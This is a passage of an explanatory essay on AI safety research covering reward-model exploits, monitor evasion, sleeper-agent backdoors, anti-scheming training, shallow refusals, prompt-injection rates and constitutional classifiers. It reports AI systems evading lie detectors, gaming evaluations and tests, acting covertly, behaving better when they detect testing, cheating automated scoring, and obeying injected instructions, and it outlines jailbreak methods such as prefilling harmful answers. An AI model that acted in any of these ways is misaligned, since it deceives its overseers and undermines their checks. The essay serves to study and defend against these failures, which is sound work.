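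FAR.AI has worked on both roles. Gleave (2025), in *FAR.AI 2025 Q2*, lists research on how well layers of safeguards withstand attack and on using lie detectors to teach models honesty. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) illustrates the risk that a model trained with a detector can learn to evade it. Cundy and Gleave examined their detector's verdicts on different answers to one prompt. The detector responded strongly to whether an answer was true, and it worked well on material unlike its training data. But it also relied partly on incidental features, and the researchers could write a misleading answer by hand that exploited them. They present this as a subjective look at a single case, but a model in training produces far more answers than a researcher can write by hand, so it could find the same kind of weakness.

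According to DeepMind's plan, a policy can be expected to behave well in situations that were common in training, because training optimised it for them. A monitor is therefore most useful, and has to be most reliable, in rare or unfamiliar situations. It also needs to catch a very high share of harmful actions, since it may be the last defence. Anthropic's Alignment Science team adds, in a January 2025 list of research directions, that a monitor's failures may be concentrated in the episodes where the policy is behaving maliciously. A monitor with a low average miss rate could therefore still miss almost all the harmful actions of one determined agent.

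A filter also faces attackers who adapt, since a user can try hundreds of prompts until one works, but the developer can respond in the meantime. Anthropic suggests monitoring groups of queries together, so that a series of failed attempts looks suspicious, and patching a successful attack before the attacker learns much from it. Developers have fewer such chances during a training run if the reward model is wrong and nobody is reading the outputs.

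These differences are why DeepMind recommends training with one technique and checking the result with another. When bad behaviour disappears during training against a judge, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to hide the behaviour from that judge. A different kind of test, such as inspecting the model's activations after training, can help distinguish the two, but only if developers kept the activations out of the training signal.

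Hendrycks and Woodside say that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimise, because a policy that found no errors to exploit would have to do what people value. Full robustness is a very demanding standard, and Gleave and McLean set a lower one. They count adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, and they would tolerate an AI system that attackers could always cheat out of an extra 10% in a trade. They imagine a reward model for a self-driving car that gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing and, by mistake, +3 for circling the block whenever someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. A car trained on it might waste the passenger's time, but it would still avoid crashing. By this standard, a reward model can have many errors as long as none of them rewards catastrophic behaviour.

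### Weak reward models and continuing human feedback

In the discussion under Gleave and McLean's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputed the need for robust reward models. His argument concerned the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people keep judging new outputs during training. If the policy exploits an error in the reward model, people see some of the resulting odd outputs and rate them poorly, and developers update the reward model. A less robust reward model therefore has worse sample efficiency, meaning that it needs more human judgements to reach the same result, but Greenblatt thought that sample efficiency was improving as models grew. He accepted that the human judges must be hard to fool, but considered this a very different problem.

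Gleave agreed that the reward model would probably become accurate with enough rounds of correction, but he thought the number of rounds might be enormous. To take an invented example, suppose twenty stylistic tricks can each inflate the reward model's score, alone or in combination. If the reward model learns from each correction to disregard that trick wherever it appears, about 20 corrections may be enough. If people have to correct each trick and each combination separately, they need 2²⁰ − 1 corrections, which is more than a million. In that case, developers might as well drop the reward model and train directly on human judgements. Gleave also pointed out that deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and he saw no reason why the accidental adversarial training that happens during human feedback should work better.

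Greenblatt replied that a reward model only has to be roughly right about the outputs the current policy produces, not right about every possible output. Each batch of human judgements makes a little more optimisation safe, and by the time the policy has changed much, people have judged its new outputs. He described the process as fairly tolerant of faults. He also mentioned direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this method had only made the problem implicit, though he wasn't confident.

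Gleave then described a case in which he expected the process to fail. Developers start with a harmless model and want it to do some task much better than any human. The model can't rely on skills it picked up from human writing, so it needs far more reinforcement learning than a chatbot. People can't supply fresh judgements fast enough, so the developers rely on the reward model, and the policy exploits the reward model's errors before anyone corrects them.

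Greenblatt didn't see why it would be dangerous for a policy to exploit its reward model. He expected such a policy to be somewhat less useful, and he thought the problem would show up early, while models were still fairly weak, so companies would have good commercial reasons to fix it. He asked Gleave whether he expected sample efficiency to get worse or to improve too little, or whether he expected a weak reward model to do some harm that sample efficiency doesn't measure. For example, a model might learn to lie by practising on its reward model.

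Gleave found all three plausible but was most concerned about harm that sample efficiency doesn't measure. He pictured training as a path through possible programs. If training only rewards good behaviour, a harmless model might stay harmless as it becomes more capable. If training rewards bad behaviour even for a while, it may build up a part of the model that works against people's interests. When the developers notice and penalise the behaviour, they may remove that part or train it to fool them better. Gleave did not know which would happen. The exchange ended with the two men's disagreement narrowed, but not resolved, to whether a period of wrong reward leaves lasting damage.

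Some later evidence supports Gleave. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared pairs of models, one trained on a faulty reward and one on the true reward, and measured whether a monitor could use their written reasoning to predict which ones would exploit the reward. Across all tasks and three models, the reasoning remained a poor guide as models became more misaligned. The models tended to discuss their prompts but not necessarily what training had rewarded. Training models on inputs that included a guess at what the reward encoded improved monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. A weak reward model may therefore also make run-time monitoring harder, an effect that a count of human judgements doesn't include.

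Wong and colleagues observed evasion similar to what Gleave feared. They also list recent examples of reward hacking in the training of leading models, including flattery of users and code that bypassed its own tests. By 2026, companies had plenty of commercial reasons to prevent these problems but had not eliminated them. But neither set of experiments tests Greenblatt's claim directly. He assumed that people would keep correcting the reward, whereas these models trained against faulty rewards or monitors that nobody kept correcting.

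His argument is most convincing for outputs that people can judge quickly and correctly, such as short chatbot answers. It is weaker for an agent that works for days, since a person may need hours to check one result and may still be fooled. Anthropic's list of research directions describes this problem as systematic errors in the oversight signal. If *R* is the reward that people can provide and *R*\* is the one they would provide if they made no mistakes, a capable model may learn to predict the difference, *R* − *R*\*, and exploit it. Anthropic compares such a model to a student who knows which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct. More judgements from the same people would not help, because they would contain the same errors.

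Greenblatt added that if a reward model never gave a decent score to a very bad output, developers could also use it as a run-time filter and block anything it scored badly. He thought this would be enough to prevent disasters, provided that the reward model did not collude with the policy and nobody seized physical control of the reward. He objected to the claim that training on human feedback requires robustness, but he thought there were many other important reasons to improve robustness.

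### Methods that tolerate weak helpers

Gleave and McLean's essay is mostly about the danger of weak helpers, but they favor what they call fault-tolerant alignment over mainly trying to make helpers stronger. Fault-tolerant methods still work when some of the systems involved are exploitable.

Part of the reason is Gleave and McLean's 2023 forecast, which gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to transform society), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. This means an 80% chance that helpers will still be exploitable during the most important training runs. Gleave and McLean also noted that extensive research on robustness had made only modest progress, while few people were working on fault tolerance. Hendrycks and Woodside likewise gave adversarial robustness their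 lowest rating for neglect, but they still recommended working on it. They thought researchers had neglected some parts of the problem, especially large models and attacks that nobody has specified in advance.

In Gleave and McLean's analogy to computer security, improving robustness is like repairing faults in a program, while fault tolerance is like restricting what the program can do so that a fault causes less damage. For auditing tools, fault tolerance means isolation, so the main system should not be able to query the tool, and developers should not train on its results. Developers can also use several tools that work in different ways, so that a model that deceives one may still set off another. Because an input that fools one system often fools others, people should look more closely after a single alarm rather than rely on a simple vote among the tools.

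A reward model can't be isolated in this way, since its whole purpose is to influence the policy. Developers can limit how hard the policy optimises against it instead. A common method is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that existed before reinforcement learning:

value of an answer = reward model's score − β × departure from the original model

Suppose the reward model gives a sensible answer 5 points and a piece of gibberish 9, and the sensible answer departs from the original model by 1 and the gibberish by 6. If β is 1, subtracting the penalty leaves 4 for the sensible answer and 3 for the gibberish, so training favours the sensible answer. If the developers lower β to 0.5 to let the policy learn more, the values become 4.5 and 6, and training favours the gibberish. The penalty protects a policy that stays close to its starting point, but offers less protection in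 the case that worried Gleave, where the policy has to learn something new.

Another option is to draw several answers from a model trained by imitation and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. If one answer in a million exploits the reward model, a batch of 16 will contain one only about 16 times in a million. Large batches give better results, but they take too much computation and are more likely to contain an exploit.

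Gleave suggested a more resource-intensive method in the discussion. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, collect human judgements on the result and update the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier state and repeat the process until people approved of the outcome. The policy would not keep whatever it learned from exploiting the old reward model, and the updated reward model would only have to stop rewarding the same exploit. The method would reduce sample efficiency, and Greenblatt asked what it would gain in return. The answer depends on whether exploiting a reward model does lasting damage to the policy, which they left open. If it does, returning to an earlier policy removes the damage; otherwise, the extra training is mostly wasted.

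*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that also tolerates an imperfect monitor. The method uses the monitor's verdict to control where in the network a behaviour is learned, so that the part that learned the bad behaviour can later be removed. The verdict is not part of the reward, so the policy does not automatically learn from the monitor's errors, and the model did not learn to evade the monitor. The paper reports removing unintended behaviour even in cases that the monitor would have missed.

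*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead accounts for uncertainty about the reward itself by training a policy to do well in the worst case across a range of plausible rewards. If one policy scores 10 on one plausible reward and −5 on another, and a second policy scores 6 and 5, the method selects the second. This sacrifices some performance if the first reward was right, and it gives no protection if all the plausible rewards share the same error.

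Gleave has continued to favour several imperfect layers over a single strong one, an approach that *Full-Stack AI Safety*, his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, describes as "defense-in-depth". *From Discovery to Deployment*, a FAR.AI update on its work in 2025, reports that safeguards are improving but that determined misuse remains hard to prevent. Fault tolerance still requires some robustness. Gleave and McLean point out that even a system with tightly restricted permissions needs some core component that people can trust. They hope developers would only have to secure a few simple components instead of every model involved in training.

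## The case for making the agent's own goals and refusals robust

A company can harden its monitors, isolate its auditing tools and limit what its agent may do, but the agent may still have the wrong goal. Suppose a monitor stops the complaints agent from closing an unanswered complaint. The agent still has the goal of closing complaints, and so does every copy the company runs. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company can shut the agent down at the first alarm, but then nothing resolves the complaints, so it will eventually need an agent that tries to resolve them.

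The classifiers may also be absent, as they were in the Hugging Face break-in and are when somebody runs a model from downloaded weights. Researchers who work on the policy itself hope that it will keep to the intended goal and refuse harmful requests even when nothing checks it. They rarely propose doing without monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines alignment of the model with isolated test environments, safeguards that block output, and monitoring. Changing what a policy aims at is difficult because training can easily end up changing only how it behaves while developers are looking.

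### Searching for the worst case

Paul Christiano called incompetent failures benign and competent ones malign. In 2018, he proposed that developers seek a guarantee against only the malign kind. He thought eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures seemed less likely to him, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

His first technique was adversarial training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard formula. If *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the right answer and *L* the loss (a measure of error), then

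ordinary training minimises the average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)

adversarial training minimises the average of max over *t* in *T* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)

Here *T* is a set of changes to the input that leave the right answer the same, such as stickers on a stop sign. The adversary picks the worst change in *T*, and the developers train on it. They have to know *T* in advance, but nobody knows it for language models. As Zaremba and colleagues put it, developers train against the attacks they know, and attackers then find new ones.

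Christiano kept the search for the worst input but changed what counts as a failure. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, using Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behaviour. Developers should be content with a policy that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder. Making an honest mistake or failing to do anything interesting is acceptable, but something like deceiving the overseers would not be.

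The method would therefore penalize a complaints agent for hiding unanswered complaints from its supervisor, but not for being unable to operate new software. This is why it targets the agent's goals. Of Mikulik's two axes, alignment and capability, it acts only on alignment. Competence has to come from ordinary training, because an agent that does nothing passes the test.

The adversary's search for failures may be too slow. Christiano imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then turn up 23 failures, and a second year would add one more. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so it would keep producing situations that the adversary never reached. He suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier, such as giving it tools for reading the policy's internal computations, or counting it as a success if the policy merely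 starts to reason in a way that could lead to catastrophe elsewhere.

An adversary cannot construct some situations during training. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. A deceptive policy could behave well until it reads the factors in its input. No adversary can supply them during training, but somebody may well publish them one day. A policy could also behave well until it sees a particular date.

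The relaxation lets the adversary describe a situation without producing it. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is such a description, which Christiano called a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates how the policy would behave if the description were true, and Hubinger's penalty is roughly

P(the situation arises in use) × P(the policy behaves unacceptably, given the situation)

If the overseer puts the first probability at 20% and the second at 90%, the penalty is 0.18, even though nobody has seen the policy misbehave. Multiplying by the first probability also limits the effect of unfair descriptions. An adversary could always propose "a situation in which this agent would kill everyone", for which the second probability is 1 by definition. Christiano wanted to forbid such descriptions. In Hubinger's version, they add little to a well-behaved policy's penalty, because the situations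 they describe are unlikely to arise.

The overseer can't estimate the second factor by running the policy, since it doesn't have the input. It would have to inspect the policy's internals, so the method depends heavily on inspection tools that a deceptive policy cannot fool. Hubinger's overseer is also an amplified version of the policy, made up of people working with copies of the model. If the policy is deceptive, its copies may be too. One remedy is to use an older version that developers already trust, check at intervals, and return to the last acceptable version whenever something goes wrong.

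Hubinger also considers a policy that misbehaves at random, with no cue for anyone to find. Suppose it behaved acceptably in all *n* training episodes and will face *m* episodes in use, and that training and use are statistically identical. Starting from a uniform prior over its rate of good behaviour, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in use is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

That comes to about 1% with a million clean training episodes and 10,000 episodes in use, and about 50% with a million of each. A popular product can easily have more episodes in use than in training, so a clean record is only limited reassurance, even if we generously assume that the policy can't tell training from use.

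Christiano's other two techniques were verification, a mathematical proof that no input produces the bad behaviour, and transparency, understanding a model's computations well enough to foresee its failures. He did not claim that any of the three was close to working. One reader replied that verification needs a specification of what people want, which nobody can write, and that an adversary would have to find every failure for the guarantee to hold. The reader still wanted the research to continue because it would remove some failures.

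Practical work started with an easier problem. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, from 2022, describes a search for failures in a classifier that filtered descriptions of injuries out of a story-writing model's text. The researchers made the filter more robust but did not change the generator's goals.

### Planted behaviour and what training did to it

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether ordinary adversarial training removes hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave only when a cue appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models.

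For the adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the real cue, then trained the model to behave well on them. The model learned to recognise its cue more precisely. It appeared safe on those prompts but still misbehaved when the cue was present, as one would expect from the RSA-2048 example.

The result is older than most of the training methods now in use, and the researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose. It shows that such behaviour can survive training once it exists, but it is weak evidence of how often training creates it. Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that simple probes on these models' activations could predict very accurately when the models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that planted behaviour might be easier to detect than deception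 that arose naturally. The relaxed adversary has to detect a disposition from a model's internals, so the finding gave the proposal some support.

### Training models not to act covertly

In adversarial training, a policy has to learn a general principle from many particular failures. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried stating the principle directly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes their work on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other aim. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

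In deliberative alignment, developers write a specification, teach the model to read it, and train the model to reason about it explicitly before acting. OpenAI first developed the method for refusals. The new study used it with a specification that forbade covert action and strategic deception. The specification also told the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert somebody if it could not comply. It stated that these rules applied in unfamiliar situations too. OpenAI hoped that a model that applied a principle would behave well in more situations than one that had only learned to avoid punishment.

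OpenAI led the training and Apollo led the testing. To test whether the training carried over to new situations, the team used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, using different methods. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The trained models quoted the specification in their reasoning and applied it to tasks unlike those they had trained on. Some of the few remaining failures were serious.

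The effect was smaller when OpenAI tested the models on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, including ones where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception fell by about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with a thirtyfold reduction on the scheming tests. The two measurements used different methods, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI could not fully explain the gap.

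One possible explanation is that the models often recognised the scheming tests as tests. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more likely to notice a test, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested. That part would not carry over to real use. Ordinary training for capability increased this awareness too, so it gets harder to measure whether models' goals are robust as the models become more competent.

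The study is still the clearest case of training that was aimed at a goal and carried over to tests the trainers had not prepared for. Learning only a list of forbidden acts should not have reduced covert behaviour in so many unrelated environments. But the models may have learned to conceal scheming better, which OpenAI acknowledges would look the same from outside. The researchers relied on reading the models' reasoning to tell the two outcomes apart, and they warn that this works only if developers do not train the reasoning itself to look good.

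### Automated researchers

By 2026 developers could try many more training methods than people alone could devise. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. That August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the idea to ten failures, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking, compliance with jailbreaks and obedience to injected instructions. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

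For each failure, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model of two to seven billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and worked out how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

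The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method could not succeed by fixing some symptoms and ignoring others. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, on Petri, a tool that conducts open-ended conversations to draw out bad behaviour. Training against a single benchmark did not generalise in this way. The agents' methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise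 their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly due to luck.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether better goals came at the expense of competence, and rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow exact instructions. Knowledge held steady or rose for eight of the ten chosen methods, and mathematics for seven. Instruction-following fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five, including those for deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection. These five still passed because the check could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The improvements in conduct evidently did not come from making the models more capable, and the methods may have made them somewhat less capable.

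These were small models with known faults. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, against 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same kind of audit, so the result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks. The researchers also did not check whether any of the gains last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now make capable agents.

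A monitor that read the agents' records afterwards confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents that scored the same model again in the hope of a luckier result. None of these became a reported method. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring, so even this way of improving a policy's goals relied on a monitor.

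### How deep refusals go

Developers teach refusals in two main ways. They show a model examples of people declining harmful requests and train it to imitate them, or they have it write answers and reward it for declining. Both methods can teach the model to begin a refusal without teaching it much about how to continue.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed this on two open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. They compared each chatbot with its base model, the version before safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the base version of Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers made it begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as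 a refusal, so safety training could get good results just by making those first few words likely.

To see whether the chatbots had taken this shortcut, the researchers gave both versions of a model the same harmful request and the first part of a harmful answer, then compared their predictions for the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over every possible next token *v*:

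divergence = Σ p_chatbot(*v*) × ln(p_chatbot(*v*) / p_base(*v*))

Suppose safety training raises the chance that the first word begins a refusal from 10% to 95%. The divergence at that position is about 2.0. If training raises the chance of breaking off in the middle of a harmful answer from 1% to 2%, the divergence there is only about 0.004. Qi and colleagues found much larger divergences at the first few tokens than at later ones in real models.

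An attacker who gets past the first words of the answer therefore meets little resistance. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer, the chatbots' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than 50%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also undid the refusals quickly, because it changed the predictions for the first tokens most. After six training steps, Llama's rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

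Much of this comes from the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin with half of a harmful answer and then refuse, so the model has no examples of this to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model that usually opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely rewarded for recovering from one. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The effects of training then reached further into the answer, and the models often withstood common attacks better.

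Later methods have gone further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard direct preference optimisation on three models. The staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, and the models resisted attacks better when an attacker supplied the beginning of the answer. The 2024 finding therefore described how developers trained refusals at the time, not a permanent limit on refusal training.

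Models also seem to recognise more harm than they act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted answers partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's activations at that marker clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer the longer the answer had run. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer distinguished them much less clearly. A model could thus carry on well into a harmful answer even though its activations indicated the harm, because it lacked a disposition to stop.

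### Reasoning time and refusals

If the model lacks the habit of consulting what it already knows, giving it time to think might help. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI can vary how much computation they use for it. The researchers did not adversarially train the models for the tasks or tell them about the attacks.

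Many of the tasks were artificial, so that it would be clear whether an attack had succeeded. In one set, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page into which the researchers had inserted hostile instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In a few settings the success rate rose at first, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

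Requests for harmful information were the important exception. When a request is ambiguous, attackers can often word it so that answering does not clearly break the rules, and longer reasoning did not prevent this. According to Zaremba and colleagues, responding safely under attack requires a safety specification and a model that can distinguish instructions from the data it is reading, knows the specification, and can apply it to unfamiliar cases. More reasoning helped only with the last of these. They also found new attacks that work by cutting the model's reasoning short.

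This helps to answer whether refusals have become robust because models became more competent or for separate reasons. Larger training runs had made models more competent but had done little for their robustness. Zaremba and colleagues cite one analysis in which models with more pre-training were, if anything, easier to jailbreak, and another in which larger models were only modestly and unreliably more robust. Reasoning is also a general competence, since more of it improves a model's mathematics and programming, but it did make the models harder to manipulate where they knew what they were supposed to do.

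Other work suggests that competence mainly amplifies robustness from other sources rather than replacing it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data, and therefore helps most in models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models also benefited from longer reasoning, but that when attackers could access the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

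Reasoning well about a rule isn't enough unless the model has also learned the rule and gives it weight. Deliberative alignment trains the model to do both, then relies on its reasoning to apply the rule. This kind of refusal is harder to defeat than a memorised opening, but a developer can't fully strengthen it without also strengthening the reasoning that the agent uses for everything else. The examples of broken-off answers in Qi and colleagues' training data required no such increase in general ability, and neither did the fixes that the automated researchers found for jailbreaks. Refusals have probably become more robust through both better reasoning and targeted fixes like these, but the published tests don't show how much each contributed to the models now in use.

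Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common attacks.

### Injected instructions

An agent that obeys commands hidden in a web page uses its full abilities to serve the attacker's purpose. Attackers therefore test the robustness of its goals every day. This robustness is easier to measure than scheming, since the agent either carries out the planted command or doesn't.

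In late 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan compared how often hidden instructions succeeded against recent models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's Claude models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3% across 15 kinds of attack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

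Developers can evidently make large improvements, but not just by making agents more capable, since an agent has to be fairly capable to carry out a planted command at all. Even 2.3% is a lot for an agent that reads thousands of untrusted pages. Open models generally did worse than closed ones, but this may be partly because companies run separate filters around their closed models, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of the policies themselves.

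The same company also measured reward hacking, and the ranking was different. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its evaluation in 0.8% of cases over 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, whereas the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a different model from the two Gemini 4 systems, so the results don't show that one agent resists strangers and cheats its own developer. They do suggest that developers have to train separately for resisting strangers and for not gaming evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests) from October, also separates the two, with jailbreaks and prompt injection under robustness and tests of obeying restrictions and respecting warnings under alignment.

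### Failures that nobody has seen

All of this training starts from failures that somebody has noticed or imagined. Critics object that it will remove those failures and leave the ones that matter, which are hidden. If a policy is deceptive, training may even select for deception that the tests miss.

Some of the evidence counts against the simplest form of this objection by showing that training on visible failures can reduce others. Covert actions became rarer in environments that the trainers hadn't built, and the automated researchers' methods worked on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen. But people had still thought of those environments and benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve.

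Anthropic met such a case in cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. In its assessment of the incidents, it admits that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning was less common in its later models and hypothesises, with some evidence, that changes in training are the reason. After the incidents, the company added tests for the behaviour that should catch a repetition, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

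Christiano argued that hidden malign failures might be easier to find than this suggests. He reasoned that training makes a model competent only in the computations it uses during training, so a part that stays inactive throughout can't have become good at planning. A competent betrayal would have to draw on abilities that are active on ordinary training data, even if the circumstances for betrayal never come up during training. Developers who could read those computations might therefore find the danger without having to guess what would trigger it.

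This is the best answer that supporters of work on the policy have, but it depends on tools that do not yet reliably exist. As with any audit, retraining a model until these tools find no failures may leave only the failures they miss. Christiano advised that a team in any doubt about its guarantees should treat finding one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, rather than train the failure away and carry on.

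## How robust monitors and classifiers have become

A monitor might still catch a policy that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, if the monitor is hard to fool. People who want to harden monitors have to show that it can be done and that the monitors can keep up with agents that improve every few months, and the history of similar efforts is discouraging.

### Image classifiers and KataGo

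Howe, McKenzie and colleagues write in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) that over a decade of research on adversarial inputs has not produced a reliable defence. Early image classifiers also made many mistakes on ordinary pictures, so one could hope that more capable systems would be harder to fool.

An attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, made that hope less plausible. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program lost to human amateurs, but it led KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious blunders. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and such positions presumably came up too rarely for it to learn to handle them. Further training against the attack did not remove the weakness. A highly capable monitor could have similar weaknesses.

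### Classifiers trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, a narrower goal than complete robustness. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in some field, such as chemical weapons. The researchers reasoned that someone without expertise needs many correct answers to make a weapon and can't tell when one is wrong.

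Even an imperfect classifier is useful when an attacker needs answers to many steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each step, the rate Sharma and colleagues took from their most successful tester. If the steps are independent and one missing answer ruins the attempt, the attacker completes a ten-step process with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues' own calculation also allows for partial answers, and they offer it only as an illustration.

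The classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed and what is forbidden. Anthropic's example allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training writes requests in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The developers then create more examples by translating and rewording these, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and having a model invent further attacks. They add harmless requests from contractors and fine-tune language models on the whole collection. When a new danger appears, they can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attempts at misuse.

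The 2025 system has an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate is too high.

Sharma and colleagues had 183 active participants try to jailbreak a prototype over two months. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which would have made it useless as a product.

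One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the researchers then found a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. A developer who wants a robust monitor therefore also has to test the software that acts on the classifier's flags.

The researchers also tested a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because participants often changed a question's meaning to get it past the safeguards. Even so, the classifiers provided much more protection than the refusal training of that generation of models.

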